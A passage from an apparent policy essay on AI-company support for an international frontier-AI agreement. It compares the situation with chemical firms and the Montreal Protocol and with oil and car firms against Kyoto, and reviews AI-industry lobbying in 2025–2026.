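| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul commitments, at launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Zhipu AI |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Paris Call, at launch | Yes | No | No | Yes | None |

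Google and Meta accepted the White House accord but not the Paris Call. They may have preferred an arrangement with their own government, or disliked some of the Paris Call's wording. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied in September that AI companies did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google's absence is harder to explain, because Hassabis had endorsed a version of Amodei's proposal.

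The absence of Chinese developers matters most. A slowdown among American labs would give DeepSeek and Alibaba time to catch up, and American companies would use this as a reason to speed up again. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association, covering matters such as testing and transparency. Companies in the two countries have accepted some similar principles in separate groups, but nobody checks whether either side follows them.

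An American lab that agreed with a Chinese one to slow down would face the same antitrust problem and probably political suspicion too. Agreeing first on definitions of incidents and methods of testing would be safer, preferably at a meeting that both governments had approved. The two countries' official dialogue could provide one. If Chinese labs took part in this work, a later treaty would not depend entirely on tests that their American competitors had designed.

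### Chemical companies and the ozone treaty

The most encouraging precedent for company support is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, American producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist further regulation. In September 1986 the Alliance switched to supporting an international limit on the growth of production capacity. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, soon backed worldwide limits too.

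The companies changed partly because they expected new American rules and did not want to be bound by them while foreign competitors were not. DuPont also believed it could make substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales. Some Europeans suspected American companies supported the treaty because they were ahead on substitutes. A company can have a selfish motive for supporting a good rule, so evidence that Anthropic would profit from strict rules would not show that the rules were wrong.

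The treaty's trade measures made it safer for companies to accept limits. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later, they also stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A producer therefore could not move to a country outside the treaty and sell back to members. The measures also gave countries that exported appliances a reason to join.

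However, industry did not always lead. In early March 1988, DuPont told American senators that it would not stop making CFCs. It reversed this decision about three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported new evidence of ozone loss. DuPont probably would not have supported strict limits without the scientific evidence and the threat of regulation.

### Oil and car companies against Kyoto

The Global Climate Coalition, formed in 1989, brought together oil and car companies, electricity producers and business associations, mostly American. It opposed binding cuts in greenhouse gases. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in a draft that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was well established, but the coalition continued to emphasise uncertainty in public.

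In 1997, industry groups including the coalition spent about $13 million on an advertising campaign against the planned Kyoto Protocol. They argued that a treaty that did not limit developing countries' emissions would damage the American economy without solving the problem. That July, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any such treaty. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. According to State Department notes for a 2001 meeting with the coalition, President George W. Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the group's input.

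The coalition was probably not the main cause of the Senate's opposition, since the Senate's unanimity suggests that many politicians already feared losing jobs to China and India. But the companies supplied these politicians with arguments and made it harder to disagree. BP left the coalition in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, as its position became embarrassing or their plans changed. By then the protocol's prospects in the Senate were already poor. A company coalition can therefore block a treaty even if it later breaks up.

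### Which precedent does AI resemble?

| | CFC producers, 1986–88 | Global Climate Coalition | Frontier labs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the harmful activity | Substitutes within reach | Few cheap ones at the time | Safer development is possible, but may be slower |
| Business at stake | About 2% of DuPont's sales | Most of the oil companies' revenue | Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, less of Google's |
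| Expected domestic rules | Strict rules seemed likely | Companies thought they could prevent them | State laws, but a president who resists limits |
| Products from outsiders | Easy enough to stop at the border | Kyoto had no trade ban | Anyone can download open-weight models |

Testing and incident reporting resemble the chemical case. Many labs already do both, and a common rule would stop a competitor from saving money by skipping them. A limit on training looks more like Kyoto, because it would affect the main business of some labs, and opponents can again argue that it would give China an advantage. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, an AI treaty could not rely on customs officers to keep out products from countries that had not joined.

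#### What companies have lobbied for

The AI industry's record of supporting rules in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Much of it concerns national or European laws, because states have not begun to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI.

In the United States, many technology companies and investors supported a ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The following month, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million. It favours a single national framework and opposes candidates who want stricter state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. An international agreement would need support from American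 politicians, who now know that voting for strict AI rules could bring expensive campaigns against them.

European companies have also lobbied for delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Union to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years. The European Commission later proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as policing and elections. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* criticised the Commission for adopting the AI providers' argument that technical standards were not ready, although the Act allowed it to issue temporary specifications instead. The delay did not cover the duties on frontier models, so the companies got only part of what they wanted. Still, the case shows that slow progress on standards, which companies help to write, can become a reason to postpone a law.

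Some labs have asked for binding rules. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Critics saw this as an attempt to exclude competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, compared the proposal to established drug companies designing an approval process that generic manufacturers could not afford. The risk of excluding competitors is serious, especially for developers of open-weight models, who have less revenue to pay for tests. Lawmakers could reduce it by exempting small models and paying for public test centres. If Anthropic opposed such changes, the critics' explanation would be more convincing.

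Companies can also support safety rules while helping their governments race to develop AI. On 3 December 2026, Mistral joined seven other large European firms in a plan to accelerate AI development, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Mistral had signed the Paris Call less than a month earlier, and the two positions are compatible because the Call does not limit the pace of development. Macron hosted both meetings, and at the later one he said Europe wanted to win the race.
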